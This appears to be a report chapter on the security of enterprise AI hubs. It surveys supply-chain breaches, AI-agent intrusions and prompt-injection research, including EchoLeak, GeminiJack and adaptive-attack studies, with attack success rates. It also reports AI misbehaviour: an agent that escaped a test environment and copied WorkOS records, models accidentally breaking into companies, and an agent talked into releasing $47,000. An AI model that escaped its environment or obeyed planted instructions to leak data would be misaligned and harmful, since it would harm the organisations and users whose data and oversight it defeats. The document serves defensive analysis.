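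IT service companies use Kaseya's VSA software to manage their clients' computers remotely and install programs on them. In July 2021 the criminal group REvil used a flaw in VSA to send those computers *ransomware*, which scrambles files until the victim pays. Kaseya said fewer than 60 of its direct customers were affected, but most of them managed computers for other businesses, so as many as 1,500 companies were hit. REvil didn't need to stay hidden because it wanted its victims to know about the attack. It struck at the start of a holiday weekend and did its damage within hours, while the SVR took months.

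The two cases lead to very different estimates of the danger to an ordinary company. Suppose the vendor of the example company's hub has a 5 percent chance each year of a break-in that reaches its customers. If the intruders exploit one customer in 180, as the SVR did, the company's added risk is about 0.03 percent, which is tiny compared with the 2 percent risk from the hub itself in the earlier figures. If they exploit everyone they can reach, the total risk rises from 2 percent to about 7. A bank or ministry should expect to be among the few that spies choose, so it can't count on the lower figure. An ordinary company has more to fear from extortion, so the hub's ability to change things, including deleting or scrambling records, matters more to it than the hub's ability to read them.

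Sisense sells software that turns data from a customer's databases and other sources into charts and dashboards. It has to store logins to those sources to collect the data automatically. In April 2024 CISA announced that it was responding to a compromise of Sisense, and urged customers to reset any credentials potentially exposed to Sisense or used to access it. The urgent job for Orion was to disconnect a server, but Sisense's customers had to find every login they had given the service and change each one at its source, because cutting off Sisense would not cancel a password that a thief had already copied. Of the four products, Sisense is the closest to an AI hub that keeps its customers' tokens on the vendor's servers.

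### Where the comparison with AI hubs holds

All these tools kept credentials that worked at any hour, with no employee present. A hub that stores long-lived tokens does the same. The ten-minute tokens described earlier would reduce what a thief could take. The vendors also had many customers, so one break-in at SolarWinds gave the SVR what Mandia called "a menu of 17,000 different companies". Some AI vendors likewise hold many customers' connections in their own cloud.

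Attackers hiding in trusted traffic would probably be harder to detect in a hub than they were in Orion. FireEye advised defenders to look for a single computer that logs in to many systems with many different accounts, which is rare in normal business, but a hub that acts for each employee does this all day. CISA suggested watching for accounts that do things outside their owner's duties, such as a personnel account opening a database of security threats. A hub's duties include opening almost anything, so a thief using its tokens would look much like the hub at work. To tell them apart, the company needs a log that links each request to an employee's question, so it can spot requests that no question prompted.

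Indirect prompt injection needs only a message that the hub will read. Nobody could have taken over Orion by emailing its owner, and the SVR spent more than a year inside SolarWinds before the backdoor shipped. Prompt injection usually gives the attacker less access, however, because a message reaches one company and often only what one employee can access. The SolarWinds attack therefore shows what can happen when someone takes over a hub's vendor or its token store, but it offers little guidance on how often planted text will work.

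The firewall remedy is also hard to apply to AI assistants. Blocking Orion's outgoing traffic caused almost no disruption because Orion didn't need to connect to unfamiliar servers, but an assistant that emails customers or searches the web does. A company could still block everything except a short list of addresses, at least for tasks that touch its most sensitive data. If the vendor runs the hub, though, the customer has no server to put a firewall around and must rely on the vendor's settings or on a gateway at the connected systems.

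### How defenders of central tools reply

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the case at the Senate hearing. The intrusions began on servers in customers' own buildings, which Microsoft could not monitor, so it spotted the attackers only when they reached its cloud. Smith therefore wanted more organizations to move to the cloud, and he wanted companies and agencies to share more of the information they kept to themselves. Microsoft sells cloud services, but its count of about 60 victims shows that a provider that monitors many customers can find what a single customer would miss. A vendor that runs a hub for all its customers can also repair it for all of them at once, while each Orion owner had to clean up its own systems.

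George Kurtz, chief executive of Microsoft's competitor CrowdStrike, testified that the forged sign-ins exploited limitations in Microsoft's sign-in software and that researchers had documented the method in 2017. CISA noted that some Microsoft 365 licenses did not include logging of the attackers' access to mail. A central provider's wide view helps customers only if the provider records the right events and shares them.

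CISA's response to the attack is better support for central tools, since CISA had nothing to sell. It let organizations with no sign of further intrusion rebuild Orion and keep using it under tighter limits. It also asked for more central monitoring after the attack. EINSTEIN, its system for watching traffic at the edges of federal networks, had missed the attack, so CISA began moving its sensors inside agencies' networks, helped by $650 million that Congress had added to its budget. The reasoning is sound, because no single agency had seen the campaign. But the new sensors also let one organization see into many networks, and anyone who took them over would have the same view.

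A central system's logs are the part that most needs to be outside its control. Microsoft found that the SVR's hackers switched off event logging on a computer before working on it, then switched logging back on afterwards. If a company keeps its only record of the hub's activity inside the hub, an intruder who takes over the hub could alter or erase that record.

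## How AI hubs and their connectors have been broken into

Most attackers who broke into AI products and connected services in 2025 and 2026 needed far less effort than the SVR put into SolarWinds. They found a key or an unprotected web address, and the system it led to already had the access they wanted.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, puts an AI chat agent on a company's website to talk to visitors. It also connects to that company's systems, most often its Salesforce customer database, so that the sales staff can follow up.

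From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder downloaded files, added a guest user and later got into Drift's cloud servers. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft kept the secrets for running its cloud servers in GitHub, so anyone who took over the GitHub account could take over the servers too. This explanation is partly inference, because Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or reached the servers, as CyberScoop noted in September. But it fits what the security firm Mandiant reported in the final summary of its investigation, that the intruder searched the code for secrets and copied them.

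The servers held OAuth tokens for the systems that Drift's customers had connected, so each customer's Salesforce data was only as safe as Salesloft's cloud account. SpecterOps suspects that most customers didn't realize this, because to them Drift was just another approved Salesforce app.

In Google's advisory on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the thieves used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18. They counted the records in each customer's database, exported them in bulk, including support cases, and then searched the exported data for passwords and keys to cloud services. Support cases can contain these because people with a technical problem often paste in whatever they think will help. The thieves did by hand what a hub does on request, searching routine records for the few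 lines that give access to another system. On August 9 they also read mail in a very small number of Google accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift.

The number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 had confirmed an impact. The larger figure includes every organization whose data the thieves could have taken, and the smaller one omits victims that haven't come forward, so the true number is probably between the two.

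Salesloft and Salesforce canceled all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce on August 20, twelve days after the thefts began. At first Salesloft indicated that customers who had not connected Salesforce were safe. On August 28, after finding that mail tokens had also been stolen, Google told every Drift customer to treat all connected tokens as compromised. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens by changing its own keys, but customers who had linked Drift to another service with a fixed key had to cancel that key themselves, much as Sisense's customers did in 2024.

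The simplest protection was not to connect Drift to Salesforce. The security firm Sophos (2025) used Drift without that link, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Companies that needed the link could have set their Salesforce databases to accept Drift's token only from known internet addresses. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of addresses. The thieves connected from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, so this restriction would have blocked them. Mandiant confirmed that Salesloft kept Drift separate from its main sales product, and found evidence of only limited scouting in that product.

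### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

This break-in began when an employee of Context.ai, a small AI company, downloaded a cheat for the video game Roblox that came with malware for stealing passwords and tokens, according to Forrester's *Game Over For Trust*. In March 2026, an intruder got into Context.ai's cloud servers.

Those servers ran AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose AI agents made documents and presentations. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications, so the product had to hold tokens for those applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies, was not a customer of Context.ai. But according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" when the product asked for permissions.

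According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used that one grant to take over the employee's Google account at work, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. The attacker read *environment variables*, settings that a customer's program loads when it starts, which often include the keys to the customer's database. Customers can mark a setting as sensitive so that nobody can read it back, and the attacker got settings that customers had not marked. Vercel says this affected only a limited group of customers. It also checked, with help from GitHub and Microsoft, that nobody had tampered with the code packages it publishes for other programmers to use. Such tampering would have made the breach much more like the SolarWinds attack.

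Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, shut down the servers and told the one customer it had identified as affected. Only in April did it learn, from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also copied users' tokens, which the shutdown had not canceled. Vercel found that the theft might have affected hundreds of the tool's users across many organizations.

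Vercel's administrators could have prevented the attack with a Google account setting that stops employees from granting broad access to outside apps. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed such access. The case supports the argument for a single official hub, because the damage came through a tool that Vercel had not bought. It also supports the argument against concentrated access, because the tool stored many people's tokens.

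### Klue, June 2026

Klue gathers intelligence about its clients' competitors for their sales staff. On June 11, 2026, an intruder used a stolen key to Klue's GitHub account to add code to the service that connects Klue to clients' systems. The code collected clients' tokens. CrowdStrike investigated but could not determine how the intruder had obtained the key, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). In *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, Poireault (2026) drew on an earlier statement from Klue to describe the key as a "legacy credential", meaning an old one that still worked.

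Klue's product linked to at least nine other services, including Salesforce, Google Drive, SharePoint and Slack, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. The thieves used automated scripts to copy business contacts, support cases and reports from clients' Salesforce databases. More than a dozen organizations confirmed that they were affected, including the password manager LastPass and the security firms Huntress, Recorded Future and Tanium. An extortion group called Icarus emailed them under the name "mr bean" and threatened to publish the data.

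The victims' expertise did not protect them because the attack bypassed their own defenses. To Salesforce, the thieves looked like Klue. Klue learned of the suspicious activity from Salesforce on June 12, and it disabled the affected service and changed its credentials that morning. Poireault reports that ReliaQuest, a security firm that was also a victim, noticed the activity before either company did.

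The Klue thieves took *refresh tokens* as well as access tokens. An access token often expires within hours, but a refresh token lets its holder request new ones, sometimes for months. The ten-minute tokens described earlier would help a company only if the connector never received a refresh token with them. Even then, an intruder who could run code inside the connector could collect new tokens as they arrived, so the company would still need to detect the break-in quickly. Klue now blocks the type of GitHub key the intruder used, and Salesloft did the same after the Drift attack. FINRA advises firms to watch for unusually many queries in a short time, which would have flagged both thefts.

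### McKinsey's Lilli, February and March 2026

Lilli is the internal AI assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. Consultants use it to discuss client work and to search more than 100,000 company documents. Unlike Drift and Klue, it belongs to the organization whose data it holds.

On February 28, 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent to attack Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform, without giving the agent a login. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent got in after finding public documentation of more than 200 addresses where programs could send requests to Lilli. Twenty-two of them required no sign-in, and one of those saved users' searches in a database.

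The agent used *SQL injection*, a decades-old attack. SQL is the language programs use to give databases commands. If a program pastes a stranger's text into a command, the stranger can add commands of their own. Lilli handled the text of each search safely, but it pasted the accompanying field names into its commands. The database's error messages repeated those names, and the agent used each error to guide its next attempt. After 15 attempts and about two hours, it was receiving live data. Prompt injection exploits the same confusion between instructions and data, but language models lack the reliable way of separating them that databases have.

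CodeWall says the flaw gave its agent access to a database of 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from McKinsey's research, but that it looked at only what it needed to confirm the problem. McKinsey has said that its investigation found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else accessed client data. Both accounts could be true, since the first live data CodeWall mentions was an employee identifier, not client data. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an outside assessment based on public information, judged the flaw credible but the claimed scope not fully supported by evidence. CodeWall also had a commercial reason to report large numbers, as its post ends with an invitation to potential customers.

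CodeWall reported the flaw on March 1. The next day, McKinsey closed all the open addresses and took down the public documentation. According to CodeWall, Lilli had been running for more than two years, and McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing. Requiring a sign-in at every address would have blocked this route, and deleting old conversations would have reduced the data an intruder could reach.

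The agent could also change the database, which may matter more than the number of messages. The same database held Lilli's *system prompts*, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. CodeWall counted 95 sets of prompts and model settings. An attacker could have rewritten the prompts with one command, without changing any of Lilli's code.

Planted text in an email affects the employee whose question leads the AI to read it, but a changed system prompt affects every answer based on it until somebody notices. An attacker could have told Lilli to skew its financial advice against a client, or to put confidential details into text that consultants would paste into documents for outsiders. The designs for splitting access described earlier offer little protection against this. Even CaMeL's planning model would follow an intruder's changes to its standing instructions. CodeWall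 says a changed prompt would leave no log trail, but that depends on the system, because a company can record every change to its database and compare its prompts with approved copies. Storing the prompts where the chat program can read but not write them would have been a stronger protection than either.

### Anthropic and Cathedral, October 2026

Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's systems under a program that lets outsiders look for and report flaws. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral's AI agents found a way in through ordinary administration, sales, personnel and IT software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws.

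The software held or gave access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its *model weights*, the trained numbers that make up a model. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, the systems also contained some customers' business contact details and basic account records.

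Cathedral's figure of less than 12 hours may leave out earlier failures. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, the case shows that the software a company buys can be much easier to break into than the products it guards most closely.

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, informed federal officials and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the program's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral's report was still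 a draft, and no independent party has settled these points.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Post and thought the findings were significant. He called outside applications that connect to a company's systems a widespread and difficult problem, but said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Limiting what the business software could reach would have helped most. For example, a tool for handling job offers doesn't need access to messages about unreleased models.

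### WorkOS, October 2026

WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, had built an internal tool that combined data from its customer database, support system and customer conversations. Anyone on the internet could reach the tool, and it accepted an easily guessed credential meant only for programmers' own computers, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. It first got in on October 25 and copied records in bulk on October 30, when an employee noticed heavy use of one of the connected systems. The researcher came forward and deleted the data. Keeping the tool off the public internet would have stopped the agent, and limiting the number of requests would have slowed it.

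| Case | Way in | Furthest reach | Who noticed | What would have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | GitHub account, then cloud servers | Customer databases, potentially at over 700 organizations | First detector unclear; Salesforce tokens canceled after 12 days | Accepting tokens only from Drift's own addresses |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Malware on an employee's computer | Keys belonging to Vercel's customers | Context.ai in part, then Vercel | Blocking broad grants to outside apps |
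| Klue | Stolen GitHub key | Salesforce data of more than a dozen clients | Salesforce and a client | No long-lived keys; alerts on bulk queries |
| Lilli | SQL injection at an open address | Chats, files and editable prompts | CodeWall, which reported it | Sign-in everywhere; prompts stored apart |
| Anthropic | Purchased business software | Salaries, transcripts, Slack messages | Anthropic in part, then Cathedral | Less access for business software |
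| WorkOS | Exposed tool with a weak credential | Sales and support records | An employee, after five days | Keeping the tool off the internet |

### Whether AI caused these breaches

Sources disagree about whether AI was to blame for the Lilli breach. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, lists AI as the entity presented as the main cause. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told readers of The Stack that the breach "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core", since missing sign-in checks and SQL injection are classic failures. Part of the disagreement may be about which AI they mean, since CodeWall's agent carried out the attack but the model inside Lilli played no part in it.

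The Drift attack would still have worked if the AI had been an ordinary program with the same access, because the thieves used only the chat agent's tokens and never the agent itself. The same is true for Klue, WorkOS and the business software at Anthropic. CodeWall would have reached Lilli's messages even if Lilli had been a plain search engine. Arcade draws the same conclusion about Context.ai, blaming the decades-old practice of letting an outside application store broad, long-lived tokens on its own servers. Arcade sells software for managing agents' access as an alternative to that practice, but the statements from Context.ai and Vercel support its conclusion.

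A more resistant model would therefore have prevented none of the six breaches. Standard security measures would have helped, such as canceling old keys, requiring sign-ins and limiting what each connection can reach.

AI still contributed in ways the test misses. It gives people a reason to connect more systems. An employee has little reason to give a slide editor access to their mail, but an agent that promises to do their office work needs that access, and "Allow All" is the quickest way to grant it. Lilli's chats were valuable because consultants had spent two years telling an assistant about their clients. The editable prompts were a new kind of target that would not exist without a model to follow them.

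AI products also need connector software, much of it new. The most common standard for these connectors is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that other companies had built around the protocol. The companies have fixed the five flaws that Alt Security made public, but many of the others still had no fix in late November. The researchers found these flaws in controlled experiments and did not report that criminals had used them.

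AI's clearest effect was on the attacking side. Agents carried out the break-ins at McKinsey, Anthropic and WorkOS, though nobody intended the one at WorkOS. CodeWall says its agent found a flaw in Lilli that a widely used scanning tool missed. Ordinary weaknesses that might once have stayed hidden for years now take little effort to find, which moves companies toward the bottom row of the earlier table on attack costs, where everything is worth attacking.

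### Hubs and connected vendors

Only Lilli was an organization's own AI assistant, and it was a hub mainly because it held copies of documents and conversations from across the firm. CodeWall's account does not describe it as holding tokens for mail or customer records. The Context.ai product was a small hub for each person who connected their applications to it, but it was a consumer service that no employer had set up. Drift and Klue were vendors with connections to their customers' systems, and the suppliers in the Anthropic case were business-software companies. The WorkOS tool resembled a hub with one shared account because it pooled data from several systems behind one weak credential, but WorkOS does not describe it as AI.

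None of these cases involved thieves taking over a company-wide assistant connected to live mail, files and chat, such as Copilot or ChatGPT Enterprise. The vendor cases are still relevant because they show what happens when thieves steal stored tokens, and many hubs store tokens too. The thieves who stole Drift's tokens mostly got customer databases. Tokens stolen from a hub's vendor could open several kinds of system at each customer, without the thief needing to find passwords in support cases.

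The cases provide almost no evidence about planted instructions. Researchers used EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw disclosed in 2025, to show that instructions planted in an email could make an assistant leak data. Such an attack needs no stolen key, so remedies for stolen keys would not stop it.

### Why the published cases are a biased sample

A breach becomes a published case only if it is noticed and disclosed. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three companies that Anthropic's models accidentally broke into during tests had not noticed. Context.ai noticed its intruder but did not discover for weeks that tokens had been stolen.

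Breaches at vendors are also much easier to notice than breaches at a single company. Suppose, for illustration, that each victim has a 2 percent chance of spotting the theft. If a thief uses one vendor's tokens against 100 customers, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If a thief uses one company's hub, the chance is 2 percent. If the two kinds of breach were equally common, the news would carry about 43 vendor breaches for every hub breach. Any small figure in place of 2 percent gives a similar imbalance. The absence of published thefts from company-wide hubs is therefore weak evidence that hubs are safe.

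CodeWall and Cathedral both sell security services and chose famous targets, so the best-known cases are partly advertisements. Reporters are more likely to cover a break-in at an AI company than a similar one at a parts supplier. Victims have reason to play down the damage.

These cases also aren't enough to estimate how often a hub is breached. That requires knowing how many companies run hubs, how many attackers have tried to break into them and how many failed, and nobody has published these numbers. The 2 percent yearly chance in the earlier calculations therefore remains an assumption.

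## Whether a hub can be stopped from obeying planted instructions

Canceling old keys and closing exposed addresses do not protect a hub from instructions planted in an email it is supposed to read. Whether a hub can read strangers' text safely depends mostly on the language model inside it.

### Why a model has no firm line between data and instructions

Databases once had the same weakness, and programmers found a reliable fix called a *parameterized query*. The program sends the database a command with gaps in it, and sends the stranger's text separately to fill them. The database interprets the command before filling the gaps, so the text cannot change the command.

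In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model predicts each *token*, a short piece of text, from all the tokens before it, whether they came from the company, the employee or a stranger.

Vendors put markers around outside text and train models to give less weight to instructions found there. This helps, but the model only learns a tendency to discount those instructions, whereas a database enforces a rule. Vendors also cannot train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because employees often want it to follow them, such as when they ask it to fill in a form according to the form's notes.

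### How a planted instruction reaches the hub's data

An email planted at the example company stays in the mailbox, so the hub can retrieve it again whenever someone asks about the same subject. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls this *retrieval-dependent persistence*. Persistence is stronger if the instruction gets into the assistant's memory feature, which adds it to every later conversation on any subject.

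A hub makes the weakness worse because it easily combines Willison's three ingredients. It may have a stranger's email and the sales director's lowest price in its context at once, and also have a way to send the price out. Training models to refuse harmful requests helps less here than one might expect, because the attacker may only need the hub to search the mail and put a link in its answer, which it routinely does for its real users.

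### Slack AI, EchoLeak and GeminiJack

Security researchers have shown this working in three widely used products, the first of which was Slack AI in August 2024. According to ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, the security firm PromptArmor found that anyone in a company's Slack workspace could plant text in a public channel, even one the victim had not joined. If a developer had stored a key to some service in a private channel and later asked Slack AI about it, the assistant could read both the key and the planted text. Its answer could then include a link that sent the key to the attacker when the developer clicked it.

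Slack first responded that all members of a workspace are meant to be able to search its public channels. That was true, and it explains why limiting answers to what the user has permission to read, as described earlier, did not help. The developer was allowed to read both messages, so every check passed. Slack then released a patch and said it had no indication of unauthorized access to customer data.

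EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025, did not require the user to click anything. An attacker could send the user an email containing planted instructions. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the user's own material and put private data into the address of an image, which the user's software then fetched automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

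GeminiJack, disclosed in December 2025, did much the same to Google's Gemini Enterprise. Attackers could plant text in a shared document, calendar invitation or email, and company data could leak when an employee ran a normal search. Google responded by changing how the product worked with its search and indexing systems.

There is no public evidence that criminals used any of the three. A victim would have seen few signs of an attack, though, because the assistant opened only files the employee was allowed to open.

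These flaws are among 36 attacks on AI products, dating from February 2023 to January 2026, that Brodt and colleagues collected. Eight of the 36 involve workplace assistants, two from 2024 and six from the following 13 months:

| Case | Product | Where the planted text came in | What could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, August 2024 | Slack | Message in a public channel | Private-channel messages |
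| ASCII smuggling, August 2024 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Sign-in codes |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Data Copilot could read |
| ForcedLeak, July 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | Web form for sales inquiries | Customer records |
| GeminiJack, December 2025 | Gemini Enterprise | Document, invitation or email | Company data |
| ZombieAgent, January 2026 | ChatGPT | Email or file | The user's data |
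| Reprompt, January 2026 | Microsoft Copilot | Link | The user's data, continuously |
| Notion AI, January 2026 | Notion | Uploaded document | Personnel data |

The eight cases show how many ways attackers can get in, but not how common such attacks are, because the list covers prominent studies and incidents. ForcedLeak also shows that a list of approved addresses, which seemed a good defense in the SolarWinds case, can fail. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, so anybody could buy it for $5 and receive the stolen records there.

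The collection's clearest financial loss came in November 2024, when somebody used direct conversation, with no planted text, to persuade an AI agent to hand over $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet.

### An agent with access to ten company systems

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of a hub. The researchers gave an agent access to ten simulated business systems, including Salesforce, Slack, Jira and Google Drive, filled with the records of invented companies. The agent could read everything and try to change anything, while a gateway blocked and recorded each attempted change. In October 2026 the researchers ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks, 2,337 runs in total. Some tasks included misleading records, which the researchers call *plants*.

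In one task, the user asks for the status of a support ticket and tells the agent to check two Slack channels for recent updates. The ticket system lists the ticket as solved, but planted Slack messages claim that it was reopened. Sixteen of the 19 models reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. In three other tasks, text planted in an internal web page, a Google Drive file and a SharePoint item each misled the models in 42 or 43 of 57 runs. Across the four tasks, planted text misled the models in about three-quarters of runs.

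That figure is not a hijacking rate, because many of the plants state a false fact instead of giving an order, and a human assistant told to check Slack might have believed the messages too. The figure for the whole benchmark, 266 runs with a followed plant out of 2,304 that produced an answer, is no better as an injection rate because most of the tasks tested something else. The four tasks do show that an attacker who wants to mislead a company, but does not want its files, can often do so by writing something untrue where the hub will look.

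Some models did better. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right status in all three runs, and in one it noted that the ticket's history did not show the reopening mentioned in the Slack messages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 noticed the same conflict in one run but still reported the ticket as open. Sadon and colleagues recommend that an agent follow the official record in such cases and tell the user about the conflict.

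No model was reliable at every kind of work. In the 12 tasks that involved confidential fields or planted documents, Opus 5.5 did something wrong in 3 of 36 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33. On refunds and order support, Opus 5.5 did something wrong in 12 of 18 runs and Astra in none. A hub does all these kinds of work, so a company that tests one in its support department learns little about how it will behave in its personnel department.

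The conditions were harsher than they would be at a careful company. The models' standard instructions did not mention safety or planted text, and nobody reviewed the agent's actions before it tried them.

### What the injection scores show

*INFUSE* (2026) measured hijacking directly, combining 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and recording 41,824 attacks on 19 models. More capable models were not necessarily more resistant, and models rarely refused a planted instruction openly. Filters built to catch abusive chat did poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings. The most effective defense was to warn the model in its own instructions, though this also affected how well some models did the task.

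People are still good at finding attacks. In a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing, and they succeeded at least once against every model (Dziemian, 2026).

Vendors' latest results are far better. Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat reports that 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, across 129 browser environments without Anthropic's additional safeguards. If the Opus 5 result includes such safeguards, the comparison may overstate the improvement. In a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5.

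A score of zero also has a margin of error. If the 129 tests were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3 percent would pass them all about one time in twenty. A browser test also covers only part of what a hub does, since a hub reads mail, chat and files from strangers too.

### What happens when attackers adapt

A defense's test score depends on who is attacking. Many tests reuse a fixed set of planted texts that worked on older models, and a defense can learn to stop those without stopping new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapted. They repeatedly tried a planted text, checked how close it came to working and had either software or people revise it.

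Most of the defenses had reported success rates near zero for attackers. The adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time:

| Kind of defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking trusted text, or repeating the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
| Separate filters that look for planted text | Low in most original reports | 71% for the best of four, above 90% for the others |
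| Running the task twice and comparing the actions (MELON) | Low in the original report | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

The filters failed because many successful texts did not look like attacks. A note saying that company policy requires an extra step resembles thousands of honest notes, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block the honest ones. Adding more filters did not solve the problem. In a contest with over 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in every scenario used to compare them with an automated search, which succeeded in 69 percent.

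Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and, in some cases, details of the defense. They asked whether a defense can be broken and did not consider the resources that would take. They also used models that are now more than a year old.

Newer models resist planted instructions better, but not completely. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall to fewer than 1 percent of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition. The Google DeepMind researchers then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and can make up to 320 attempts per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model take an action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health reading when the user had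 asked it to book a tutor.

With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of scenarios in which each model held out was:

| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that builds its hub on one of them to save money or keep its data in-house would give up most of this resistance, unless it adds strong protection outside the model.

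These results may overstate the danger of serious harm. The researchers chose harmless planted goals to test whether a model sticks to its user's request, not whether it recognizes a crime. A model might follow a planted order to log a health reading but refuse one to send out the customer list. The researchers reply that attackers can build a harmful result from steps that each look innocent. They also switched off the protections that Google normally runs outside its models and let the attackers see how the target responded to each attempt.

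An outsider attacking one company's hub usually can't see that, but an attacker who practices on a private copy of the same product can, and then has to send only the text that worked. This weakens one of David C's suggestions, to watch for failed actions as a sign that somebody is still refining an attack.

### One success in a thousand attempts

Suppose the example company's hub reads 5,000 outside messages a day and one in a thousand contains a planted instruction. That is 5 attempts a day, or 1,825 a year. If each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in a year is:

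1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁸²⁵

| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 84% |
| 0.01% | 0.18 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 0.018 | 1.8% |

The earlier calculations gave the hub a 2 percent yearly chance of a breach from all causes. Planted text alone would stay below that level only if no more than about 1 in 90,000 attempts succeeded. Opus 5's score of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts is roughly 0.13 percent per attempt, close to the second row. By this estimate, a model that resists more than 99.8 percent of attempts would still obey a planted instruction within a year at most companies like this one.

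The formula can be badly wrong, however, because attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attempt against an older model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38 percent of the time within ten tries and 99 percent within 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. Some situations seem to resist nearly every attack, so more attempts against them add little.

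In the extreme case, one planted text in a hundred always works on a given hub and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is still 1 percent. An attacker who sends the same text 1,825 times in a year has a 1 percent chance of ever succeeding, while one who sends 1,825 different texts is almost certain to succeed. Bulk spam is closer to the first case, so the table overstates the danger from it.

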